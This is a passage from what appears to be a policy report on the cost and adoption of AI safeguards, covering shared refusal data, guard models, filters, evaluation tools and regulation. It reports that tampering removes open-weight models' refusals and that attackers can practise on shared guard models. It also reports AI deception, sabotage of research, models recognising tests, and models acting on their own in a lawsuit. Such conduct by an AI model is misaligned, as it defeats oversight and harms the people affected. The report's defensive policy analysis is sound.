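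Across these cases, cost explains little about which safeguards the large companies adopted. It is most plausible as an explanation for developers such as university groups and small developers that adapt existing models, but these are also the developers about which least is known.

### How a study could isolate cost

A convincing study would need the price of a safeguard to change for reasons that have nothing to do with the developers' own wishes. Suppose somebody publishes a free collection of labelled documents for filtering biology, while the price of filtering chemistry stays the same. Researchers could then compare how many developers filter each subject before and after. The effect of the price cut on a group of developers is approximately

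E = (B₁ − B₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

B₀ and B₁ are the shares of developers that filter biology before and after the release, and C₀ and C₁ are the shares for chemistry. Subtracting the change for chemistry removes the effect of any general growth in concern about safety, provided that concern would otherwise have grown equally for both subjects. In a hypothetical example, biology filtering rises from 10% to 40% among small developers and chemistry filtering rises from 10% to 15%, so E is 25 percentage points. If E is only 5 points among large developers, the release had a much larger effect on small ones, as the cost hypothesis predicts.

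The other explanations predict different responses to a robust safeguard that suddenly becomes free.

| Explanation | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Cost | Small developers adopt it; large ones already have it |
| Little exposure to harm | Developers with customers or liability at stake adopt it; those that give weights away mostly do not |
| No working technique | Adoption stays low unless the safeguard also survives outside tests |
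| National rules | Adoption varies by country and changes when the law does |
| Conviction | Adoption follows the developer's stated aims, whatever the price |

To separate the effects of resources from those of openness, the study would need small and large developers of both open and closed models. Companies that release both kinds are especially useful because the same organisation funds both. Google has closed Gemini models and open Gemma models, and OpenAI has closed GPT models and the open gpt-oss models. A consistent difference in safeguards between a company's open and closed models of similar ability could not come from the company's wealth.

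Researchers comparing developers' safeguards need to compare models of similar ability, because a weak model may not need expensive safeguards. Otherwise, they might conclude that a small developer couldn't afford such safeguards when it had reasonably decided its model didn't need them. They would also need to know each developer's revenue, safety spending and legal exposure, most of which are private.

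The study should also measure robustness with the tests described earlier, but developers may not allow them. Casper and colleagues point out that some major open-weight developers do not reliably protect good-faith testers from legal action, and that some restrict safety testing in their terms. Researchers might therefore need permission from the companies they want to assess, and those with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to refuse.

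A study would also struggle to recruit enough developers. To detect a rise in adoption from 20% to 50% with the usual 80% power and 5% false-positive rate, it would need about 40 developers in each group. Few organisations train leading models, so most participants would have to be adapters or makers of small models. Adapters cannot filter pre-training data, so for them the study would have to vary the price of something they can use, such as expert testing of a guard model. Researchers could offer that testing free to a randomly chosen half of the adapters that apply. Random selection would make the two halves similar in conviction, exposure to harm and national rules, leaving price as the main difference.

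## Lowering costs with shared datasets and tools

Many developers need the same labelled documents, guard models and tests, and copying them costs almost nothing. If one organisation makes one of these and gives it away, everyone else avoids the fixed cost of making it, which a small developer may be unable to pay.

### One fixed cost instead of many

Suppose 40 small base developers each want to filter one hazardous subject out of their training data. Expert labels cost $200,000, roughly what the WMDP collection cost, and running the filter costs each developer $9,800, as estimated earlier for a small model. The developers would spend $8.4 million in total if each bought its own labels, but sharing one set would reduce the total to $592,000, or $14,800 each.

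If n developers each make a tool at cost F and adapt it at cost a, together they spend n(F + a). If one of them makes the tool for all, together they spend F + na. Sharing saves (n − 1)F but doesn't reduce the cost of adapting the tool.

Economists call such a tool a public good because one developer's use doesn't leave less for the others, and the maker can't easily exclude those who don't pay. Markets tend to supply too few public goods. If each of the 40 developers would gain $10,000 from the labels, together they would gain $400,000, twice the $200,000 cost, but none would pay that cost alone.

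A large company may gain enough from a tool to fund it alone. A company that runs a busy service, for example, needs a guard model anyway and may lose little by publishing it. Voluntary sharing should therefore produce many tools that large companies need for their own products, but few that mainly protect other people.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) recommends that policymakers treat the means of checking AI systems, including verified "ground truth" data, as public goods. It argues that firms that deploy unchecked AI keep the gains and pass much of the risk to everyone else. Free tools address only part of that problem, because a developer that bears none of the harm still has no financial reason to use them.

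### Refusal and preference datasets

Refusal-training data is the cheapest safeguard to share. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset, which records people's judgements of a model's answers so that developers can train models to give better ones. The dataset contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, labelled with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It has separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so developers can see where the two conflict.

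Labelling 265,000 pairs by hand would take about 8,800 hours, or $177,000 at $20 an hour, assuming two minutes a pair. The computing for a refusal-training run on 10,000 examples costs around $50. A free dataset therefore removes nearly all the expense, provided the developer is allowed to use it. The *PKU-SafeRLHF* page from AIMS at Stanford University lists a licence that excludes commercial use, so a university group could train on the data but a travel agency probably could not.

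Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, released WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 safety-training examples. It also released WildGuardMix, which has 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories, and a finished guard model called WildGuard. A developer that uses WildJailbreak still has to mix its examples with general ones, train the model and check whether it now refuses harmless requests. Ai2 did this with a Llama 2 model and warns that the result is "not bulletproof", especially in languages other than English and in long conversations.

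Finished tools seem to attract more users than raw data. In November 2024, Ai2's page on Hugging Face showed 26,700 downloads of the guard model WildGuard and 3,170 of the dataset WildGuardMix. By July 2026, software vendor Mixpeek's *wildguard* page listed 106,000 downloads a month for the model.

Download counts are a rough guide to adoption because one automated system can download the same file many times. PKU-Alignment's Hugging Face page showed 157,000 downloads of its PKU-SafeRLHF dataset in May 2025, while its *PKU-SafeRLHF* collection showed 6,570 in March 2026. The fall could mean that developers lost interest or that a few automated systems stopped running.

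None of this data gives an open-weight model lasting protection, because tampering reverses refusal training whether the examples were free or expensive.

### Guard models

Developers can choose from many free guard models. Meta publishes Llama Guard, Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that provides free safety software. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) compares Mistral's guard model of the same name, which has 3 billion parameters, with ten others that have between 4 and 20 billion.

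Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard sort content into categories their makers fixed in advance. These categories can be a poor fit for a small business, since a discussion of hacking may be acceptable on a security research site and harmful elsewhere. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* says adapting most guard models to a new setting requires retraining. With Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator instead writes the policy in ordinary language.

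Shieldstral turns every policy into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. The model produces one number for "yes" and another for "no", and the software converts them into a score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

By default, the guard model flags content that scores above 0.5. It answers with a single token and runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before answering, which makes it more expensive to run.

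Both models averaged an F1 score of 84.9% on text benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were violations with the share of violations that the model caught. On a separate test of unfamiliar policies, the larger model scored 94.1% and the smaller one 91.3%.

Shieldstral also shows how one shared resource can make another cheaper to build. Of its 54.1 million training examples, 45.2 million came from open text datasets. Using these datasets still took a lot of work, because their categories conflicted and some labels were wrong. The researchers designed a separate conversion process for each dataset by hand and used a language model to recheck the labels. In a validation test on unfamiliar policies, a version trained only on public data caught 46% of violations. Adding examples written by a language model raised this to 95%, but also increased false alarms.

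An adopter benefits from that work without repeating it, but still has to write a policy, host the guard model and decide what happens to flagged messages. It also has to test the result, and using a free guard model doesn't by itself lower the earlier estimate of $174,000 for expert testing. A test under one firm's policy may not reveal weaknesses under another's.

Some shared guard models cover a single danger. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* announces a free classifier, made with the Canadian research institute Mila, that stops chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves. It can run on an ordinary processor at very low cost. However, it checks only the chatbot's answers, one at a time, so a service would need other safeguards too.

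ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw. A guard model that can't be recalled protects small businesses from a supplier that might raise its price or close, although the same permanence is a danger when a model is hazardous.

A shared guard model can be a robust safeguard for a hosted service if it passes demanding tests. It doesn't protect downloaded weights, and Casper and colleagues don't include such filters in their list of safeguards with distinct value for open-weight models.

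### Testing software

Shared tests reduce the cost of checking whether a safeguard works. The UK's AI Security Institute published Inspect, a toolkit for building and running evaluations, in May 2024. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that a companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations and that over 240 people have contributed to the toolkit. The evaluator Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that would have taken it months to build. METR, another evaluator, built its own testing platform on Inspect.

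Much of the expense lies outside the toolkit, because evaluators also need a secure place to run untrusted code, computing power for large models and a system for recording and controlling requests to model providers. The AI Security Institute says nearly every serious evaluation team builds this infrastructure from scratch, so it has published its own methods and some of its code. A small developer could copy the design but would still need engineers and chips.

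Anthropic's Petri tests models for tendencies such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. An "auditor" model simulates situations for the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The user has to pay for all three models and read enough transcripts to know whether the judge is reliable.

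These tools can reveal which safeguards are superficial, but they don't protect a model. Finding superficial safeguards in an open-weight release requires tampering tests. Casper and colleagues identify two shared toolkits for these tests, including TamperBench, described earlier. They find that neither fully solves the main difficulties, such as results that change with the attacker's settings, and that no toolkit covers the full range of attacks. Most tests use fine-tuning, but an attacker might also merge the model with another or delete some of its weights.

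### Filters and filtered models

A shared filter could help produce an open-weight model with lasting protection. *Deep Ignorance* came with its filtering code, data and several trained models. Developers of base models can reuse the code, but they still have to run the filter and train a model from scratch.

The released models are useful to researchers but aren't ready for commercial use. Their makers stopped training once an unfiltered version had learned enough biology for the experiment, and skipped the instruction training that turns a base model into an assistant. An adapter that wanted to build a product on a filtered model would have to accept poor performance and do the instruction training itself.

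Casper and colleagues note that several groups have published their general methods for selecting training data. Developers often block sites with a lot of adult or toxic material, though they follow no common standard. Blocking these sites does little to remove specialist knowledge of weapons. Companies that do filter hazardous knowledge often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used, so other developers can't learn from their successes or failures.

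A free filter for one danger may not help with another. Casper and colleagues review evidence suggesting that removing a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, while removing toxic text or a very narrow topic does not.

| Shared resource | Makers | What it saves | Work left for the user | Lasting protection for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildJailbreak | PKU-Alignment, Ai2 | Writing and labelling examples | Training, checking for wrong refusals | No |
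| Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral | Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI, Mistral | Building a guard model | Hosting, testing and, for the last two, writing a policy | No, though they can protect a hosted service |
| Inspect, Petri | AI Security Institute, Anthropic | Writing evaluation software | Computing, secure systems, interpreting results | None directly |
| *Deep Ignorance* filter | EleutherAI and partners | Designing a biology filter | Filtering and full pre-training | Yes, within the limits found in tampering tests |
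| *Deep Ignorance* models | EleutherAI and partners | Filtering and pre-training | Post-training; weak general performance | Yes, within the same limits |

### Whether sharing favours superficial safeguards

One comparison covers eleven guard models, while reusable filters for hazardous knowledge are scarce. This imbalance among free tools is only weak evidence that sharing has mostly made superficial safeguards cheaper, because fewer filters may be needed. Only developers of base models can use a pre-training filter, and one good filter per subject might be enough for all of them.

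A free dataset can replace an estimated $177,000 of labelling for refusal training. The WMDP collection saves a base developer as much as $200,000 on filtering biology data, about 95% of what it would otherwise cost. Sharing has therefore made filtering, a fairly robust safeguard, much cheaper too, at least for base developers concerned about biology.

Adapters have not gained in the same way. They can use free refusal data and guard models, but to benefit from filtering they need a filtered open-weight model good enough to compete with unfiltered ones. Until one exists, the free safeguards they can build into published weights will be mostly superficial.

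Free superficial safeguards could discourage developers from adopting robust ones. In the earlier break-even example, a developer that bore all the harm needed 20 million users to justify a robust safeguard that cost $2 million more than the superficial one. If the superficial safeguard had cost $500,000 and then became free, the difference would rise to $2.5 million, and the developer would need 25 million users.

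But the rule assumes that the developer would have bought one of the two safeguards. Many small firms might otherwise have bought neither, and a free guard model is a clear improvement for them. A developer that saves $500,000 may also spend some of it on expert testing.

### Evidence from adopters

The closest evidence to a measured effect comes from online platforms. Coop is ROOST's free system for reviewing suspicious content and reporting child sexual abuse material to the American authorities' clearing house. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports one adopter's estimate that it cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. It also quotes the chief executive of Kyodo, a messaging platform, who credits Coop with greatly improving child safety and catching previously undetected threats.

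The adopter that estimated its own saving at 95% serves tens of millions of users, so it is hardly small. Its estimate covers tools, but not necessarily the people who operate them. ROOST says smaller platforms often can't afford commercial products or the engineers to build their own, so they would plausibly benefit from shared tools. Even so, cheaper content review on a messaging platform is weak evidence that a small AI developer would adopt a robust safeguard. Apollo Research's switch to Inspect is closer to AI development, but Apollo is a specialist evaluator that would have tested models anyway.

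### Hazards of common tools

If many services depend on one guard model, they can all fail together. Testers took about 1,736 hours to find a weakness in Anthropic's guard model. If 100 services shared a guard model that strong, and one such weakness worked on all of them, an attacker would spend only about 17 hours per service. An attacker can also download a shared guard model and practise on it where no operator can notice or ban them. An attack might not transfer as well between services with different policies. Once somebody fixes the weakness, every service can install the fix, though nobody can force them to.

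Using AI to build safety tools can spread mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI checks AI, blind spots become correlated and people trust the result too much. In Shieldstral's training, a language model helped decide which public examples to discard. If that model consistently mistook some kind of attack for harmless text, the examples that could have taught Shieldstral to recognise that attack would be the most likely to be discarded.

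Shared tools also become outdated. PKU-SafeRLHF's main dataset was last updated in October 2024, before many current attack methods and models existed. Petri needed new material within months. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes to make tests more realistic, because models could recognise that they were being tested. The third version can test a model with the same instructions and surrounding software it has in normal use. A shared tool therefore has maintenance costs as well as the fixed cost of making it, and maintenance is also a public good that every user would prefer somebody else to fund.

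English dominates many of the resources. Of the 13 text benchmarks that Calvi and colleagues use, 11 contain only English, though the other two cover 17 and 28 languages and contain over four-fifths of the test examples. A high average could still hide failures in a particular language. An adapter working in a minority language is likely to have less money for testing and fewer free tools.

Filtering has the same difficulty, since a list of English technical terms will miss many hazardous documents in other languages. Casper and colleagues list the number of languages on the internet as one reason filtering is hard to scale, along with cost and the fact that harm depends on context.

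The most valuable material for a filter may be too dangerous to publish. When experts label the papers most relevant to biological weapons, their list could also help someone build one. Researchers must therefore apply for access to the collection of biology papers behind the *Deep Ignorance* keyword list. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the collection less of a public good, and an unknown small developer may find it harder to get approval than a famous laboratory.

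Publishing only the finished filter reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker could use the filter to find hazardous papers. A filtered copy of a public dataset has a similar weakness, since anyone with the original can compare the two and see what is missing. Releasing a model trained on the filtered data reveals much less, which is another reason a good filtered model would be so useful to adapters.

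### Who pays, and why

ROOST had raised more than $27 million in corporate and charitable money for its first four years, according to its launch announcement on PR Newswire. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) names Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord as the companies behind it. These companies run services that children use or could use, so they have their own reasons to want better child-safety tools. ROOST aims to reduce duplicated work, but it reported in its review of 2025 that some of the most urgently needed open tools were still unavailable, especially for child safety.

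Other supporters emphasise independence from large companies. Mozilla's *ROOST* compares the project to the foundations that maintained shared software for an earlier generation of the internet. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, says a handful of large companies shouldn't decide on AI safety in private. Public institutes also have the advantage of not needing a return from each tool. The AI Security Institute needed Inspect for its own work, and outside contributors make the toolkit more useful to it.

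Large developers can gain credibility by sharing their safety tools. Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would regard its results as neutral. A competitor might reasonably distrust a safety score from software that Anthropic controls. Publishing a guard model can also improve a company's reputation, even if the company doesn't change its main models. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that Mistral offered a framework for moderating inputs but no further tests of its models' capabilities. Mistral later released a guard model, Shieldstral.

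Some companies also want to influence regulation. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announces a group that will build and share open security tools. HotHardware reports that the alliance opposes blanket restrictions on open frontier models and asks governments and companies to fund shared datasets, evaluations and attack simulators instead. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, so it would benefit if governments agreed. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that Microsoft, IBM and Cisco joined at the start, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not.

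These motives fit the prediction that companies will mostly share what their own products, reputations or political aims require. A filter for hazardous biology has fewer likely sponsors, because most of the people it protects are not customers of the companies that might fund it. Such a filter need not be expensive. At $200,000 a subject, ROOST's first $27 million could have paid for labels on 135 subjects. But training a leading filtered model for adapters would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a large base developer or a government would have to provide it.

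## Choosing a policy that rewards robust safeguards

A government that wants better safeguards can pay for shared tools, require tests, assign liability or change what it buys. These policies differ in which developers they affect and in whether they reward safeguards that withstand attack or well-written documents. For example, a policy that works on Anthropic may not affect a Chinese company that posts its model weights online.

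### Which developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Its main duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

*Deep Ignorance* puts the training of one of its models at 3.14 × 10²² operations, or about $53,000 at the rental price assumed earlier. Reaching the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million at the same rate, so no small base developer comes near it. The exemption is deliberate, since the law's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they also state that such companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

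New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now uses the same $500 million threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what legislators first proposed, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could in principle ask for better evidence than the law requires.

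Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $17 million at the same price. Developers of these models must carry out adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless their model poses systemic risk. The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

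| Law | Main duties fall on | Evidence of robustness required |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | A safety framework that the developer writes for itself |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same group | A similar framework; a state office can add rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
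| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Adversarial testing, including for open-weight models |

The choice of threshold matters a lot for open weights. The large developer imagined earlier trains a model with 700 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 4.6 × 10²⁵ in total. That is well above the European threshold but less than half the Californian one. However, California also counts operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

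A revenue threshold is even less suited to open-weight developers, because they may have a powerful model and little revenue. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the California threshold, yet in 2026 it released what CAISI called probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Under SB 53, it would have to publish at most a short transparency report, and only if it had used enough computing power. Alibaba and Meta are far above the revenue threshold, but such thresholds still place few requirements on some of the developers with the least financial reason to protect their models.

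Computing thresholds exempt almost all developers who adapt existing models. On the most natural reading of SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used 10²⁶ operations on the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat an adapter as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modifications take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that much computing would cost about $5.6 million. Removing a model's refusals, the modification that matters most, costs tens or hundreds of dollars, so a computing threshold cannot cover it.

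### What the laws reward

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. The law does not specify how well a safeguard must work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

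A vague framework is therefore safer for the developer than a precise one, because it contains fewer commitments that the developer could break. Smaller frontier developers must report even less. Their transparency reports must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but need not cover tampering.

A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be the most useful provision for distinguishing robust from superficial safeguards. A company that called its refusals tamper-proof after its own tests had shown otherwise could be breaking the law. A company that had never run the tests could plead good faith, which the law accepts if the statement was reasonable. The ban therefore gives developers some reason not to test their safeguards.

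SB 53's definitions also fit closed models better than open-weight ones. Developers must describe how they secure *unreleased* weights, but this duty ends for any model whose weights they publish. One kind of reportable incident is an unauthorised modification of the weights that causes injury or death, but most open-weight licences authorise modification. A disaster caused by a modified open model could still be reportable in another category, as harm from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does treat publishing weights as deployment, because its definition includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying".

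The penalties are small. In the earlier example, a robust safeguard cost $2 million more than a superficial one. A single $1 million fine could not justify that expense even if detection were certain. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation could justify it only if the chance of detection exceeded two in three. European fines are larger, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

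California legislators weakened their bill in concessions to opponents. According to the committee's analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP that New York's bill was similarly weakened under pressure from the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul's stated objection was that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A precise testing requirement would have met that fair objection as well as a lighter law did.

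### What compliance costs

The best-known official estimates of compliance costs concern a different part of the EU AI Act, its rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, or about 4%, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A company without a quality management system would also need one, which the study behind the assessment estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

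These figures led to a dispute over the Act's cost to small firms. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that such totals assumed the worst case for every firm. Many firms already have a quality management system, and most AI systems are not high-risk.

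Both sides have a point. The quality management system is a fixed cost, so a small firm without one would be at a disadvantage. But the estimates predate the final law and cover documentation, oversight and record-keeping. They don't include the cost of a safeguard that survives tampering, so they are of little use for estimating what it would cost to require one.

A rough calculation shows the scale of compliance costs under the American laws. Suppose a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue needs ten more people, at $300,000 each, to write its framework, assess risks and report incidents. They would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6% of revenue. A company with 20 times the revenue might need 30 people, which would cost under 0.1% of revenue. Compliance would therefore be a heavier burden for the newly covered company, but it would be unlikely to force either one to close.

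SB 53 places its costs on Anthropic and its largest competitors and spares nearly every other developer. Critics often argue that AI regulation protects incumbents, and the committee's listing of Anthropic among the bill's supporters gives that argument some support. But the argument would be stronger against a rule that required expensive testing from every developer. With thresholds as high as California's, the more likely problem is the one in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, where a newcomer under looser scrutiny gains by offering less safety.

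### Audits and required tampering tests

An audit can check whether a developer followed its framework or whether its safeguards work, but only the second kind of audit rewards robustness. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company ran its planned refusal benchmark, but a superficial safeguard can pass that test.

A tampering test need not be expensive for a small model. Suppose an evaluator tries nine kinds of tampering, as Hossain and colleagues did, and runs each with 20 settings at $100 per run. The computing would cost $18,000, about a tenth of the assumed price of expert testing for Anthropic's guard model. Larger models cost more to attack, but their developers usually have more money.

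Setting the pass mark is harder. All 21 open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tested became highly harmful under the most effective attack, so a law requiring refusals to survive tampering would in effect ban open weights. A rule could instead require developers to publish the estimated cost of undoing each safeguard, or to show that the model would not be too dangerous after tampering. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both tested for danger after tampering before releasing open weights. A rule requiring such tests would not restrict weak models, however easily their refusals can be removed, and would give developers of strong models a reason to filter their training data.

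Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly the stronger their evidence that it is safe. They want government AI safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and test methods, and point to the UK institute's "safety cases", structured arguments that link a precise claim about a system to evidence. They also warn against scrutinizing closed models rigorously while giving similarly capable open models very little scrutiny.

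Open-weight models have to be tested before release. EY describes a 2026 US executive order that formalised voluntary federal review before release, following agreements in May that gave CAISI early access to several companies' models. The administration had shelved an earlier draft over fears that it would slow innovation. A voluntary review mostly attracts developers that already care about the result or about their standing with the federal government.

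### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's companies signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

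The companies have since agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, with minimum internal standards due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls are working, which is the right question. But the companies set the standards themselves, so a company could choose controls that make the audit easy to pass. The accord also creates no legal duty, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement.

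It is unclear whether the accord covers open-weight models. Its reported wording applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models and makes no exception for those that publish weights, as at least four signatories do. But none of the reported commitments covers tampering or what happens after someone downloads a model, and controls that monitor a model "during training and deployment" are hard to apply to copies on other people's machines. Meta or OpenAI could satisfy the accord by testing an open model before release, but could also argue that the accord doesn't apply because its open models are not at the frontier.

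All six signatories are American. The Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba made no commitment, and an agreement that might include them looks unlikely soon. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal within days of the signing.

### Liability and insurance

Liability raises *s*, the share of harm that a developer bears in the break-even rule. It rewards protection that works, because a developer saves money only if the harm doesn't happen. Current state laws make little use of it. SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The United States Studies Centre reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, called SB 53 a transparency law and SB 1047 a liability law.

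Courts may fill some of the gap. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege that the company broke a California computer-fraud law even though its models acted on their own. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This warning suggests that liability already affects large closed developers, which can be identified and have money to lose.

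Open-weight developers are harder to hold liable because a victim would have to show that the original developer, rather than whoever altered the model, was responsible. Legislators could tie responsibility to robustness. For instance, the original developer might be liable for harm by an altered copy if undoing the model's safeguards cost less than a set amount, and protected if its tampering tests had met an agreed standard. Developers would then have a financial reason to raise the cost of an attack, and evaluators would have a reason to measure that cost well.

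Small developers need insurance as well, because they cannot pay for a catastrophe. The company in the earlier example is worth $5 million, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. If the law required the company to carry $2 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $2 million, so a $2 million safeguard that removed the risk would pay for itself. With $100 million of cover, the fair premium would be only $100,000, and the company would keep its superficial safeguard and pay the premium.

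An insurer would also have its own money at stake, so it should want a tampering test rather than a refusal score. But there are no past claims from which to price the risk of a biological attack, and a policy covering an open-weight model would have to last as long as copies remained in use. Insurers might refuse to sell one, and compulsory insurance would then stop small developers from releasing capable open models, including some with good safeguards. Liability and insurance have little effect on a foreign developer with no assets in the country.

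### Grants, computing and purchasing

Public funding suits developers that would adopt robust safeguards if they could afford them. California's law provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) says would widen access for researchers and start-ups. The cluster is still only a plan. A consortium must deliver a design by January 2027, and even that requirement depended on state funding.

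Free computing would help with some safeguards more than others. It could cover the $9,800 of chip time for a small developer's data filter, but not the larger expenses of paying experts to label hazardous documents or attack a guard model. A developer could also use the chips to train a more capable model with the same weak safeguards, unless the grant restricted their use.

Hedlin proposes that the American government set objective criteria for performance and safety, then commit to paying developers whose open-weight models meet them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. Hedlin thinks it would need to commit tens of billions of dollars.

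Even a small part of such a fund could pay for the filtered model that adapters need but cannot make. But if the government's criterion for safety were a refusal benchmark, it would pay billions for superficial safeguards. Developers would find it much harder to earn the full payment with such safeguards if the fund paid part on release and the rest after outside testers had spent six months trying to restore the filtered-out knowledge.

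Hedlin also wants agencies that benefit from customised models to favour secure American open-weight models over closed ones. But an agency that runs a model on its own machines gains almost nothing from tamper resistance, because the danger comes from other people who download the same model. Purchasing officers will reasonably ask about accuracy, price and data security. They would ask for a tampering test only if the government told them to, as a way of using its purchasing power to protect the public.

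Hedlin also suggests that closed developers sell "distillation rights", which would let American open-weight companies train on the outputs of the strongest closed models. This would make open models cheaper to build, but they can also learn hazardous knowledge from those outputs. The contract could require the seller to filter the outputs.

Grants and purchasing do not bind foreign developers but can still influence them by example. Hedlin compares sharing methods for safer open weights to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If China's developers could copy a filter for free, they could no longer use price as an excuse, but they would still have commercial reasons to leave hacking skills in a model.

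### Legal protection for outside testers

Protecting testers costs a government almost nothing and raises *d*, the chance that somebody recognises a superficial safeguard. Some developers' terms restrict safety testing, so a researcher who finds a weakness may face a lawsuit or lose access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and not to suspend their accounts.

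Existing law, SB 53, forbids retaliation against employees who assess serious risks and report them. Legislators removed contractors from that protection, and it never covered independent researchers. This gap matters because outsiders can run tests the company chose to skip, whereas employees can only report what the company has found.

People testing open weights can download the model and work in private, so they needn't worry about account suspension. They mainly need assurance that licence terms or computer-crime laws won't be used against them. A law protecting them would have to exclude anyone who publishes a working attack on a dangerous model or shares an altered copy and then claims to have been testing it. Testers also need funding. Without it, legal protection will bring more attention to famous models and very little to an adapter's chatbot.

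### Hosting platforms and export controls

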